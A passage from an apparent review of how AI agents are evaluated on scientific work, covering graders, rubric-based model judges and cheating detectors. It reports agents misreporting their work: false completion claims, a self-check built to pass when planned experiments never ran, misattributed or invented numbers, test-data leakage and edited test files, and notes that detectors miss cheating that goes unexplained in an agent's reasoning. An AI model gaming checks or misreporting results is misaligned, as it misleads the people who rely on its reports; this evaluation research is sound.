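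Comparing the final state with a target also misses anything the agent does and then undoes. In one of Fei and colleagues' tasks, the agent must remove Wi-Fi from a hotel's list of amenities and then restore it. These steps leave the list unchanged, so an agent that skipped both would match the target on that part. Fei and colleagues plan to add checks on intermediate behaviour and support for more than one acceptable outcome.

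### Where state comparison fails for science

StateForge's environments resemble hotel and order systems, where the right final state is usually known. In an experiment, valid methods can end in different states. A chemist who repeats a doubtful measurement uses more dye and adds another entry to the log, so good work would fail an exact comparison with a reference run. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, accepts any final state in a specified set. For the dye task, that set could allow any amount of dye use and any new log entries, as long as the reference sample and raw recordings are unchanged.

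The comparison can also be too lenient, because it does not detect a copied constant.

Comparing states cannot show whether a conclusion is true. If an agent writes that light makes the dye fade, the grader can confirm that the sentence is in the report, but not that the experiments support it. The target change comes from a reference run, so if the reference analysis is wrong, agents will have to repeat the mistake to pass. State comparison is therefore good for protecting samples and data, but the scientific answer needs a separate check.

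### Required files in FrontierChallenge

*FrontierChallenge* (2026) checks the files that an agent hands in. Each task includes a description of the objective, fixed input data, the available software, a list of required deliverables and an evaluation procedure. In one task, the agent receives 18 microscope images of a gap in a layer of cells, taken from two groups at 0, 12 and 24 hours. It must measure how fast the cells close the gap and test whether the groups differ. It hands in a script, two tables, two plots and a report.

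The grader checks the files, numbers, formats and figures. It also checks whether the code runs and whether the files agree with each other. GPT-5.6 Sol judges whatever a program can't check. According to *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a model from the same developer, the grader program still computes the final outcome.

Twelve models each attempted 97 of the 300 tasks once. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code tied for the best pass rate, completing 20 tasks each (20.6%). GPT-5.6 Sol also had the best average score, 87.9 out of 100. These models date from August 2026 or earlier. In September, newer models more than doubled the top score on Terminal-Bench-Science, so 20.6% probably understates what agents can do now.

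*FrontierChallenge* concludes that agents are far from reliable at completing whole workflows. But when a task counts as complete only if every requirement is met, even a good agent can have a high average score and a low completion rate. If a task has thirty independent requirements of equal weight, and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, its average score is 95 out of 100, but it meets all thirty only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰).

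GPT-5.6 Sol's results do not quite fit this model. If each task had thirty such requirements, an average of 87.9 would imply a pass rate of 0.879³⁰, or about 2%, but it passed ten times as many tasks. Either the tasks have fewer requirements, or its mistakes are concentrated in some tasks.

The six electrochemistry tasks are harder to explain. The best average score on them was 94.9, yet none of the 13 combinations of model and scaffold passed any of them. If the 78 attempts had failed for unrelated reasons, I would expect at least a few passes. More likely they shared a cause, such as a requirement that no agent meets or one that the grader doesn't credit even when an agent meets it. Grading an expert's solution would help to tell which, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

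The judging procedure could contribute to this. The judge scores each of its criteria three times, the grader averages the scores, and a task needs at least 99.9 points to pass. A single zero on a 3-point criterion therefore lowers an otherwise perfect score to 99, which fails. If each verdict on perfect work had an independent 95% chance of giving full credit, a perfect submission with ten judged criteria would need thirty correct verdicts and would pass only 21% of the time. The paper doesn't give the judge's real error rate, but it reports that 85% to 97% of failed submissions in electrochemistry, analytical chemistry and materials characterisation lost credit on judged criteria, compared with 43% in quantum chemistry, where the best pass rate was 60%.

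The pass rate is still the more useful number for someone who wants to hand over a job without checking the result. It is less useful for judging scientific ability, because a missing axis label and a wrong conclusion each count as one failure.

An agent's claim to have finished is very weak evidence that it succeeded. The final message claimed completion in 641 of 849 failed Claude Code runs (75.5%) and in 90.1% of the runs that passed. Of the runs that claimed completion, about 14.5% had passed, compared with 12.5% of runs overall. Some of these claims may have been honest, because the check looked only for certain wording. An agent can truthfully say that it completed an analysis and still omit a table.

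### Turning published conclusions into checkable answers

*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers conclusions that are statements rather than numbers. Its 21 questions are based on five published studies in single-cell biology, which measures gene activity and other properties in individual cells.

Some benchmark developers treat a published claim only as a candidate for the right answer. They first try to reproduce it from the data that the agent will receive, and drop it if they can't. After review, they express the conclusion in a fixed vocabulary, with terms for things like cell states, the direction of an effect, or the lack of evidence for a mechanism. They add wrong options that common shortcuts would lead to, set conditions that fail any biologically incompatible answer, and accept synonyms where appropriate. A program can then grade the answer, whatever method the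 agent used.

In one question, the agent must decide whether one family of signalling molecules dominates communication between human and monkey cells in embryos that contain both. No family clearly dominates once the agent accounts for the direction of the signals and the make-up of the database, but an agent that relies on the raw counts may choose the largest family. Only 2 of 50 runs passed. Another question compares tumour cells attached to immune cells with tumour cells on their own. The researchers collected the cells after attachment, so the data can't show whether a difference caused the attachment or resulted from it. No agent passed, often because the agents claimed a causal direction anyway.

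Diks and colleagues also swapped two labels in one dataset and left the measurements unchanged, to see whether agents would examine the data or rely on what they expected. Many agents changed the result back to the textbook version. This test is debatable because the labels were wrong, so an agent that suspected a mix-up was right, although it should have reported the discrepancy instead of silently correcting it.

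Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which newer models have since replaced, did best, passing 16 of 63 runs (25.4%). It passed 8 of the 21 questions at least once but only 2 in all three attempts. On 5 of the questions, no agent passed a single run, which could mean that those questions are hard or that the accepted answers are too narrow. Diks and colleagues acknowledge that their grader will fail some valid claims they did not anticipate. LatchBio's *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, about a sister benchmark, warns that stronger models may find valid analyses that the benchmark's grading does not allow for.

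Simulated data make it easier to establish the right answer. Li and Ho (2026), in *GeneBench-Pro*, simulate the data for 129 problems in genomics and related fields, and set out rules for what makes an answer checkable. Several of them would apply to the dye task:

- The target is what a correct analysis can recover from the data. If noise makes the best estimate from a recording 0.0206, the grader should accept values around 0.0206 even though the simulator used 0.0200.
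- Plausible wrong analyses must give clearly different answers. Li and Ho test this by running them.
- Nearby reasonable thresholds for discarding bad data must lead to the same grade.

Even so, Li and Ho later withdrew 3 of the 103 problems in the first version of the benchmark because of fatal flaws, and significantly redesigned 54, partly to make them harder. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the current problems. GPT-5.6 Sol passes 28.7% of the suite, and the Pro version passes 31.5%.

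### False passes and false failures

CORE-Bench gives agents the code from a published paper and asks them to reproduce specific results, but its grader has marked some correct answers wrong. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from December 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 78% with the Claude Code scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, who had submitted the scaffold, pointed out several grading errors. The benchmark's team then checked the agent's answers by hand, accepted its answers to eight affected tasks, and removed another task because its dataset was no longer online, which raised the score to 95%.

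The agent's score on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard rose from 77.78% to 95.5% after the corrections, which corresponds to 35 of 45 tasks before and 42 of 44 after. The original grading had therefore marked at least 7 of the agent's 42 correct solutions, or 17%, as failures.

Some of the errors came from the way the team set tolerances. They ran each task three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval. For three runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the usual formula is

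x̄ ± 4.30 · s · √(1 + 1/3) ≈ x̄ ± 5.0s.

If all three runs give exactly the same number, the interval has zero width, so an answer that differs only by rounding error fails. In other cases, the question had more than one valid reading, or the agent used a correct method that the team did not expect.

The benchmark had been in use for some time before these errors became apparent. When the team created it, the best agent scored about 20%, so there were few correct solutions for the grader to reject. The effect is easy to calculate. Let s now be the share of tasks that an agent truly solves, α the share of unsolved tasks that the grader passes and β the share of solved tasks that it fails. The score is

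s(1 − β) + (1 − s)α.

With α = 5% and β = 10%, the same grader has very different effects on weak and strong agents:

| Truly solved | Score | Share of passes that are false | Correct solutions failed, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 33% | 1% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 0.6% | 9% |

The weakest agent leaves nine times as many tasks unsolved as it solves, so a third of its passes are false even though the grader wrongly passes only one unsolved task in twenty. Almost all of the strongest agent's passes are real, but its score is 8.5 points too low. Builders of a hard new benchmark should therefore read the passes first, and builders of an old one that agents have nearly mastered should read the failures first. The CORE-Bench post describes rechecking only failed answers, which can raise a score but never lower it.

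If α and β were known and the same for every agent, we could calculate the true share of solved tasks from the score, but these error rates can differ between agents. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) examines a grader in τ-bench that resets the database and carries out the reference solution to find the correct final state, but does not restore the agent's version afterwards. This does not affect τ-bench's own score, because τ-bench captures the agent's database before the reset. But Chen's software scored each run again after the session, so it often graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work.

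Correcting this lowered the success rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5%. If the faulty scoring never failed a correct run, it passed about 83% of the runs that should have failed. The four agents' success rates each fell by between 24 and 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first.

### Hardening the dye task with control runs

Like Wen and Liu, Chen uses control runs, where a run that does nothing must fail and a run of the reference solution must pass. Chen adds two more controls. A run that states the required outputs without making the required changes must fail, and a run that gives the answer in an accepted alternative form must pass. *Anchor* reports that its reference solution passed all 300 tasks and that doing nothing passed none.

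Chen also tested these controls, and five checks on how a grader handles the state, by planting 57 defects in graders. Together, the controls and checks detected 54. But none of them detects a grader that accepts numbers too far from the right one, which is a serious gap for scientific tasks. A careless analysis is therefore a useful extra control.

Suppose the builders of the dye task try six control runs on each version. One agent does nothing. Another has no access to the spectrometer and reports the published constant, 0.020. A third records some data for show, then guesses 0.016. A careless agent takes readings at 0 and 100 seconds but skips the blank. One expert measures a blank and fits the curve, while another needs no blank because its fit also estimates the background. The results below are calculated for this invented task, except the experts' results, which assume fairly low noise.

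| Control run | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | passes | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| No data, reports 0.020 | passes | 27% pass | 4% pass | fails | fails |
| Guesses 0.016 | passes | 27% pass | 4% pass | 4% pass | under 0.01% pass |
| Skips the blank | passes | 73% pass | fails | fails | fails |
| Expert with a blank | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
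| Expert without a blank | passes | passes | fails on some slow dyes | fails | passes |

In version 1, the true constant is always 0.020, the grader accepts anything within 30% of it, and the results file comes with 0.020 already filled in to show the format. All six controls pass, so a pass is not evidence that an agent did the work. An evaluator who had tried only the experts would have missed the problem.

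Version 2 starts with an empty results file and draws a new constant for each run, evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.005 to 0.05. The agent is told that the constant may differ from the published one. An agent that does nothing now fails, but one that always answers g still passes whenever the true constant is between g/1.3 and g/0.7, which covers log₁₀(1.3/0.7), or 27%, of the tenfold range. The careless agent passes more often, because its error is less than 30% for the slower dyes.

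Version 3 narrows the tolerance to 5%. This cuts the chance of passing with a fixed answer to log₁₀(1.05/0.95), or 4%. Skipping the blank now always fails, because it makes the result 11% to 53% too low.

The narrower tolerance also shows that the task doesn't provide enough data for the second expert's method, even though the method is valid. The task allows only 100 seconds of recording, in which a dye with a constant of 0.005 fades by 39%. The curve bends so little that the fit can hardly separate the fading from the background.

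In version 4, the builders try to stop the guessing by requiring the simulator's log to show a blank and a recording. The agent without a spectrometer now fails every time. The guesser makes both measurements, ignores them and still passes 4% of the time. The expert who doesn't need a blank fails every time. The new rule makes the benchmark worse, and a builder who tested only the first expert would not notice.

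Version 5 no longer requires a blank but still requires a recording, since every valid method needs one. It allows 600 seconds of recording, long enough for the slowest dye to fade by 95%. The agent must also measure three dyes with independently chosen constants and get all three right. This reduces the guesser's chance of passing to 0.043³, or less than one in ten thousand. But an expert who gets each dye right 98% of the time now passes only 94% of the time.

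Each control has to run many times, because a measurement that is usually good enough can occasionally fall outside the tolerance. If an expert's method passes all 20 runs, the true rate of false failures could still be as high as 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 3% takes about 100 passes in a row. In a simulator, the builders can script both experts' methods and repeat them with almost no effort.

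## Model judges for reports and for signs of cheating

Open research questions have no known answer, so the grader, unlike the one in the dye task, has no reference answer to compare with a submission. It has to read the report, code and records and decide whether they support the conclusion. Programs can do little of this, and experts are slow and expensive, so benchmarks use model judges. In FrontierChallenge the judge grades only what a program can't check, but on open questions it does nearly all of the grading.

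### Writing a scientist's standard as a rubric

Suppose a harder version of the dye task asks why a newly made dye fades, and nobody has studied that dye before. If we ask two judges whether a report on it is good science, they may disagree and have no way to settle the matter. A rubric replaces the question with narrower ones:

1. Does the report name a cause?
2. Does the log show an experiment that changed this cause and kept other conditions fixed?
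3. Does every number in the report match a recorded result?
4. Does the report deal with at least one other explanation?

None of these prescribes a method, so an agent can pass with an experiment the rubric's author never thought of. A judge can also notice problems that a score would not show. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote benchmarks and a model judge reviewed them. In one draft, the agent cited a chapter of a statistics book, but the judge found that the saved file was the home page of a university school.

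An agent can satisfy a rubric's wording without doing the work the rubric is meant to check. To meet the fourth condition, it could write that it considered heat and thought it unlikely, without warming a sample. The rubric's author could require the report to name the experiment that rules heat out, but then the agent could name an irrelevant one. Someone who understands the chemistry still has to decide whether the experiment rules heat out.

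### 135 papers on fifteen open problems

The largest test of this approach on open scientific questions is *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), in which Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 directions came from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and were unpublished as far as the scientists knew. About half are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

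The scientists also stated what a successful follow-up must achieve. Claude Opus 5 drafted the instructions and rubrics from their answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits. An agent gets the original paper with its code and data, and has to submit a new paper with code and execution logs. The instructions disclose every condition in the judge's rubrics. The agent has internet access and no time limit, and the researchers restart it up to five times if it thinks its work is incomplete.

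A paper has to pass three gates, which the judge grades separately:

- *Integrity*: the numbers trace to the logs, the code matches the described method, and the paper does not claim work that the agent never did.
- *Completeness*: the submission contains all the required files and records.
- *Sufficiency*: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

GPT-6 Astra judges each submission four times. A condition counts as met only if the judge accepts it at least three times, and a gate requires all its conditions to be met. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each.

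| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity gate | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
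| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

None of the 135 papers passed all three gates, and 114 failed the integrity gate. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and none met every condition for sufficiency.

The all-or-nothing rule explains some of this, but not the zeros in the integrity column. If the integrity gate required only 90% of its conditions, 31 papers would pass instead of 21, and the six agents at the bottom would still have none. The rule matters more for the other gates. At 90%, 15 papers would be complete and 12 would meet the scientist's standard. Many of the missing items were records, such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation, and 128 papers had inadequate records of this kind. A missing plan is a fault because readers need the plan to rule out selective reporting, but it differs from failing to reach the scientific target,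 which the judge found in 83 papers.

### What an integrity failure consists of

Of the 114 papers that failed the integrity gate, 90 described a method that did not match the code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent never did. Many had more than one of these faults.

In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch program included only one setting. It then wrote a program to check that everything had run, but based it on the launch program's list instead of the original plan. The check reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the run logs and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them. In 34, an agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the result instead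 of trying again.

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 papers as "not honest", which goes further than the evidence. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined the judge's written reasons. Typical faults were a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another that reported ten repeats when the agent had run nine. These are serious errors in a scientific paper, but the judge's verdict doesn't show whether the agent was careless or deceptive.

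Alfaqeeh and colleagues add that overt misconduct, such as invented results written directly into the code or leakage from test data, almost never occurred. Such invented results appeared in only two papers, but leakage was more common. Lee and colleagues count 23 papers in which the agent used held-out data during development.

### Agreement with the scientists

To test the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the original papers' authors to read three of the follow-ups to their work, without knowing which agent had written them. Lee's team then split the scientists' responses into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubric covered each one and whether the judge agreed with it.

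| What the scientist was judging | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Major weaknesses, as a reviewer | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The judge matched every verdict on the question the rubrics were designed for. It also found 78% of the weaknesses that a reviewer would raise, but only 48% of the criticisms about quality and impact.

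However, these figures only measure how well the judge finds faults. A judge that failed every paper on every condition would have agreed with all the criticisms the rubric covered. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often the judge fails sound work. It also used papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but none by GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent, whose papers are the most likely to be sound.

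One disagreement is a real example of an agent meeting a rubric's wording but, in the scientist's view, not its intent. The follow-up proposed a new model of the forces between atoms, and two conditions required that published work motivate the method and that the paper engage with that work in substance. The judge accepted both because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones. The scientist agreed that the paper made these comparisons, but objected that they only summarised earlier work and did not explain why the new method took the form it did.

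### Agreement between judges

A judge should also reach the same verdict when it reads the same paper again. Each judge graded 52 of the papers four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times on 86.5% of them, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual integrity conditions (92.7% against 87.6%). Both results are possible because one changed verdict on a condition can change the grade of a borderline paper, while several changed verdicts can leave the grade of a failing paper the same. A judge that rejected every paper would be perfectly consistent, so GPT-6 Astra's strictness partly explains its consistency.

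Agreement between the two judges was much weaker. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the official prompt and rubrics, usually only once each. Opus 5.5 passed 12 on integrity, GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, and the two gave the same verdict on 22. They agreed on individual integrity conditions 81% of the time, but with so many easy verdicts, chance would produce much of that agreement (κ = 0.38). Nobody has checked which judge was right where they differed, so the figure of 114 failures depends on the choice of judge.

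GPT-6 Astra also graded its own papers and put them first, which is an obvious reason for suspicion. Earlier studies that Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite found that language models can recognise and prefer their own text, and that the order in which a judge sees the candidates can change its verdict. The comparison of the two judges gives the share of integrity conditions that each one failed, averaged over the 30 papers:

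| Developer of the agent | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 also found the fewest faults in OpenAI's papers, so their lead is not just due to GPT-6 Astra favouring its own developer. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 lowered the failure rate most for Anthropic's agents (by 8.6 percentage points, against 2.2 for OpenAI's), but the difference between the groups is not statistically significant. It also arises partly because GPT-6 Astra had failed so few conditions in OpenAI's papers that the rate could not fall much further. Opus 5.5 recorded 63% fewer failures than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's papers and about half as many in Anthropic's. Thirty papers are too few to rule out a bias either way, and the judges differed in their scaffolds as well as their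 models.

### Tracing a number to its source

About 2.4 of the rubric conditions per paper check whether numbers match the records, while an average paper contains about 147 numbers to try to trace. A judge that reads the paper will probably check little beyond the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that tries to trace every number that has at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent.

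In one paper, the agent reports that an entropy in a quantum simulation rises to 0.8749 bits. The program traces this number in three steps:

1. It searches the agent's result files for values that round to 0.8749 and finds two. One is 0.87487, stored under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits".
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper (C) with the words in the entry's name and file path (E). The score is |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|), which is high when the two sets share many words and the entry has few unrelated ones. This entry scores 0.38, well above the threshold of 0.12.
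3. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers between 0.8739 and 0.8759. None of them finds an entry that scores as high, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The program then certifies the number. Another paper reports an error of 0.1000 for one of its methods. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match, which scores 0.11, is a setting from the training configuration. The program does not certify the number, and the people who checked it by hand agreed that it did not come from the result the sentence describes.

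A complete trace would continue from the stored value to the code that produced it and check that the code does what the paper says. The program stops at the stored value, so the judge has to check the code. The papers did worst on this part, failing 52% of the conditions on whether the code matched the paper, compared with 38% of those on whether numbers traced to records. Even a complete trace does not make a result correct. In the dye task, the agent that skipped the blank could trace its incorrect value of 0.0154 to a real fit of real readings.

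Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the program's verdicts with human labels. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 had the right source. But it certifies only about a third of the numbers that a person can trace. In a sample of papers set aside for the final test, 19 of the 31 numbers it did not certify were traceable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error.

They also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the three best-matching entries for each number. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, compared with 7 for the program. In the part of the sample not used for tuning, the model and the program both accepted 52 numbers, of which 51 were traceable. A benchmark could reasonably use the program to certify the numbers it can, and a model to decide which of the rest a person should check first.

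### Misplaced numbers and invented ones

Of the 53 untraceable numbers, only 6 were missing from the agent's files altogether. The other 47 were in the files, but the paper misreported them, for example by giving a standard deviation as a mean, a single run's result as an average, or the baseline's result as the new method's. From this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues draw their main conclusion, that agents in this benchmark usually attach real numbers to the wrong experiment and seldom invent numbers.

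Their own control test weakens this conclusion. When they shifted each number slightly, so that it was certainly wrong, about 87% of the shifted numbers still appeared somewhere in the agent's files. The files contain so many numbers that an invented result would usually match one by chance and be counted as misplaced. For example, one of the 47 is an overhead factor of 1.57 that matched a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, and it is very unlikely that the agent copied its result from there. The cases where an agent confused two similar experiments are more convincing, but the study does not show how many of the 47 are like that.

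GPT-6 Astra, the judge, may have missed problems in Claude Opus 5.5's papers. It accepted 90% of their integrity conditions, close to the share it accepted in GPT-5.6 Sol's. But the same program certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's and 76% of GPT-6 Astra's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 gets its headline numbers right but that its other numbers are no easier to trace than those of weaker agents.

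Another possibility is that Opus 5.5 names its results in ways the program can't match. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that the program works equally well for all agents, because it certified 50% of the traceable numbers in Sol's labelled sample and 49% in everyone else's. But they had chosen the samples so that about 40% of the numbers were certified. This would bring the two percentages closer together even if the program worked much better on Sol's files.

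### Looking for cheating in run logs

Model judges can also read a run log to check whether an agent cheated. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for instance by editing the test files. They found that a model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases, and that adding hidden tests helped little.

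Research logs are longer, and the cheating is harder to recognise. For example, a judge may need to know whether a file contains test data to tell whether training on it is legitimate. Li and colleagues, who work mainly at Meta, built HackBench to measure how well judges find such cheating. It contains 169 logs of GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 carrying out 13 machine-learning research tasks. Agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it, so only 41 of the logs contain cheating that the agents did themselves. To make the other 128, GLM-5.2 inserted cheating commands into existing logs and adjusted the later outputs to fit. Two other models checked the results, and the researchers settled the models' disagreements by hand.

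A median log has 264 commands (the mean is 358), and the median number of cheating commands is one. The judge has to list the commands that make up the cheating. *Precision* is the share of the commands it lists that really are cheating, and *recall* is the share of the cheating commands that it lists. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a log has one cheating command and the judge lists that command and one innocent one, its precision is 50%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 67%. If it lists only the innocent command next to the right one, all three are zero, even if it correctly suspected the run. Li and colleagues calculate the scores for each log and then average them. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average F1 of 64.88 out of 100. Rounded to one decimal place, the results were:

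| Judge | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.5 | 67.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.0 | 54.8 | 68.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.7 | 56.6 | 54.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9 | 55.2 | 57.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.0 | 44.7 | 38.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.3 | 37.4 | 33.0 |

Opus 5's F1 is lower than both its average precision and its average recall because a log with high precision and low recall, or the reverse, gets a low F1. The judges did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the best score today may be higher. The natural cases are probably easier to detect than cheating in general, because GPT-5.6 Sol found the candidates and the benchmark excludes any cheating it missed.

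Opus 5's score of 64.88 is not the percentage of cheating runs it detects. Every log in HackBench contains cheating, so a judge that flagged every run would always be right. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often a judge flags honest runs, which matters a great deal when most runs are honest. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small detector that catches 83% of cheating runs and flags 5% of honest ones. If 50 out of 1,000 runs contain cheating, it will flag about 41 of them and about 48 honest runs, so more than half of the runs it flags will be honest.

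The detector also depends heavily on what agents write about their own actions. Given a random cheating run and a random honest one, it ranks the cheating run as more suspicious 95% of the time. When Belenky and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, this fell to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The detector would therefore have much more trouble catching an agent that cheats without comment or gives an innocent explanation. A large model judge may rely less on this text, but it can also be misled by a plausible explanation.

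*BenchShield* (2026) gave a model judge the task description, the run log and the outcome, and asked whether the agent had cheated. The judge was right only 36.4% of the time. It missed 65% of the cheating runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones. *BenchShield* concludes that a log alone does not contain enough information. But a judge that only lacked information should perform at about chance, and this one did worse. Probably it also applied a different standard from the one used to label the runs, or the cases were unusually deceptive.

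Missing information is still a problem for model judges. Suppose an agent edits a test file, but the grader replaces that file before running the tests. A judge can see the attempt to cheat in the log, but can only learn from the grader's code that it had no effect. To decide whether a pass was earned, the judge needs that code and a record of how the score was computed.

Checking a judge's suspicion against the submission also helps. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a judge reviewed 3,810 passing runs. When it suspected that an agent had taken a solution from a project's version history, the researchers compared what the agent had retrieved with what it submitted. A match is much stronger evidence than the judge's opinion. Two people also independently labeled a sample of 39 runs, only about 1% of the total.

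A benchmark can detect the use of planted shortcuts without a judge. Roth and colleagues used such shortcuts in text games, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends them to command-line tasks. It misses any cheating that does not touch the planted files, so its rates are a lower bound. Its logs could be used to measure how much cheating a judge misses, but they are less useful for measuring false accusations, because an agent may have used a shortcut that nobody planted in a run the benchmark did not flag.

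## What a published score depends on and what it predicts

A model's published score depends on the scaffold, the budget for each run, which tasks the organisers kept, and luck. This is true even if the tasks are sound, the grader makes no mistakes and no agent cheats.

### The same model in two scaffolds

In November 2026, the *SciWorkBench* team published results for nine models on 98 tasks. They ran four of the models in both Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. The mean scores, out of 100, were:

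| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Claude Code minus Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32.85 | 46.97 | +14.12 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.82 | 47.42 | +6.60 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 37.63 | 32.04 | −5.59 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.59 | 22.12 | −15.47 |

The four models average almost the same score in the two scaffolds (37.1 in Claude Code and 37.2 in Codex), so neither scaffold is better in general. But GLM-5.3-Flash beats Gemini 3.5 Flash by 25 points in Claude Code and loses to it by 5 in Codex, so a table that listed only one scaffold would give the wrong impression of both models.

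The team repeated few of the runs, so chance may explain some of the differences, though probably not the two largest. In Claude Code, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 9 to 20 points higher in biology, in chemistry and materials, and in physics, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15 to 18 points lower in all three. The effect on Seed2.1 Pro is less convincing because it reversed in physics.

The paper doesn't establish why the scaffolds matter so much. One plausible reason is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI trained these four models, so a model may work better with one company's tools and instructions than with the other's. The team also ran Claude models only in Claude Code and GPT models only in Codex, so the experiment doesn't show how either company's models would perform in the other's scaffold.

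### Effort, time and money

GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex has the best mean score on SciWorkBench, 57.38, and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code is 0.07 points behind. Sol ran at its maximum thinking setting, however, and Opus 5 only at "high". Sol was also the judge. The team removed the agents' names from what it read, but with a gap this small, even a very slight preference for its own style would decide first place. On Terminal-Bench-Science both models ran at maximum effort and task-specific tests did the grading, and there Opus 5 leads by 30.0% to 22.4%. (GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are newer than any GPT or Claude model that SciWorkBench tested, so 57.38 is probably no longer the best an agent could do.)

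The effort setting alone can change a model's rank on a leaderboard. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Opus 5 completed 44.33% of the tasks at maximum effort and 36.89% at high effort. Muse Spark 1.3 completed 39.25% at maximum effort, so whether Opus 5 ranks above it depends on which Opus 5 setting is used.

A score is easier to interpret when the developer reports the budget with it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The times are simulated, but they rule out that the newer model scored higher only because it worked longer. Both percentages are far above those on Snorkel AI's list, probably because OpenAI and Snorkel AI score the tasks differently, so two scores aren't necessarily comparable just because they carry the same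 benchmark's name.

Costs differ far more than scores do. On Terminal-Bench-Science, running Claude Fable 5 cost $14,180 and running GPT-6 Astra cost $4,997. Astra also passed about three times as often, so each of Fable 5's passes cost nine times as much. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed only 15.7% of its attempts, but its runs cost $386 in total, so each pass cost about a third as much as one of Astra's. Flash is therefore good value for a laboratory that can recognise a good result cheaply, but for other laboratories the 84% of attempts that failed are a serious problem.

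### A level that the organisers choose

The SciWorkBench team received 647 candidate tasks and kept 98 (15.1%). They selected for scientific validity, realism, completeness, and reliable running and grading. These criteria should make the score more trustworthy, but they also limit the kinds of problems it covers. Scientists have many messy problems with no agreed answer, which the team would have rejected early.

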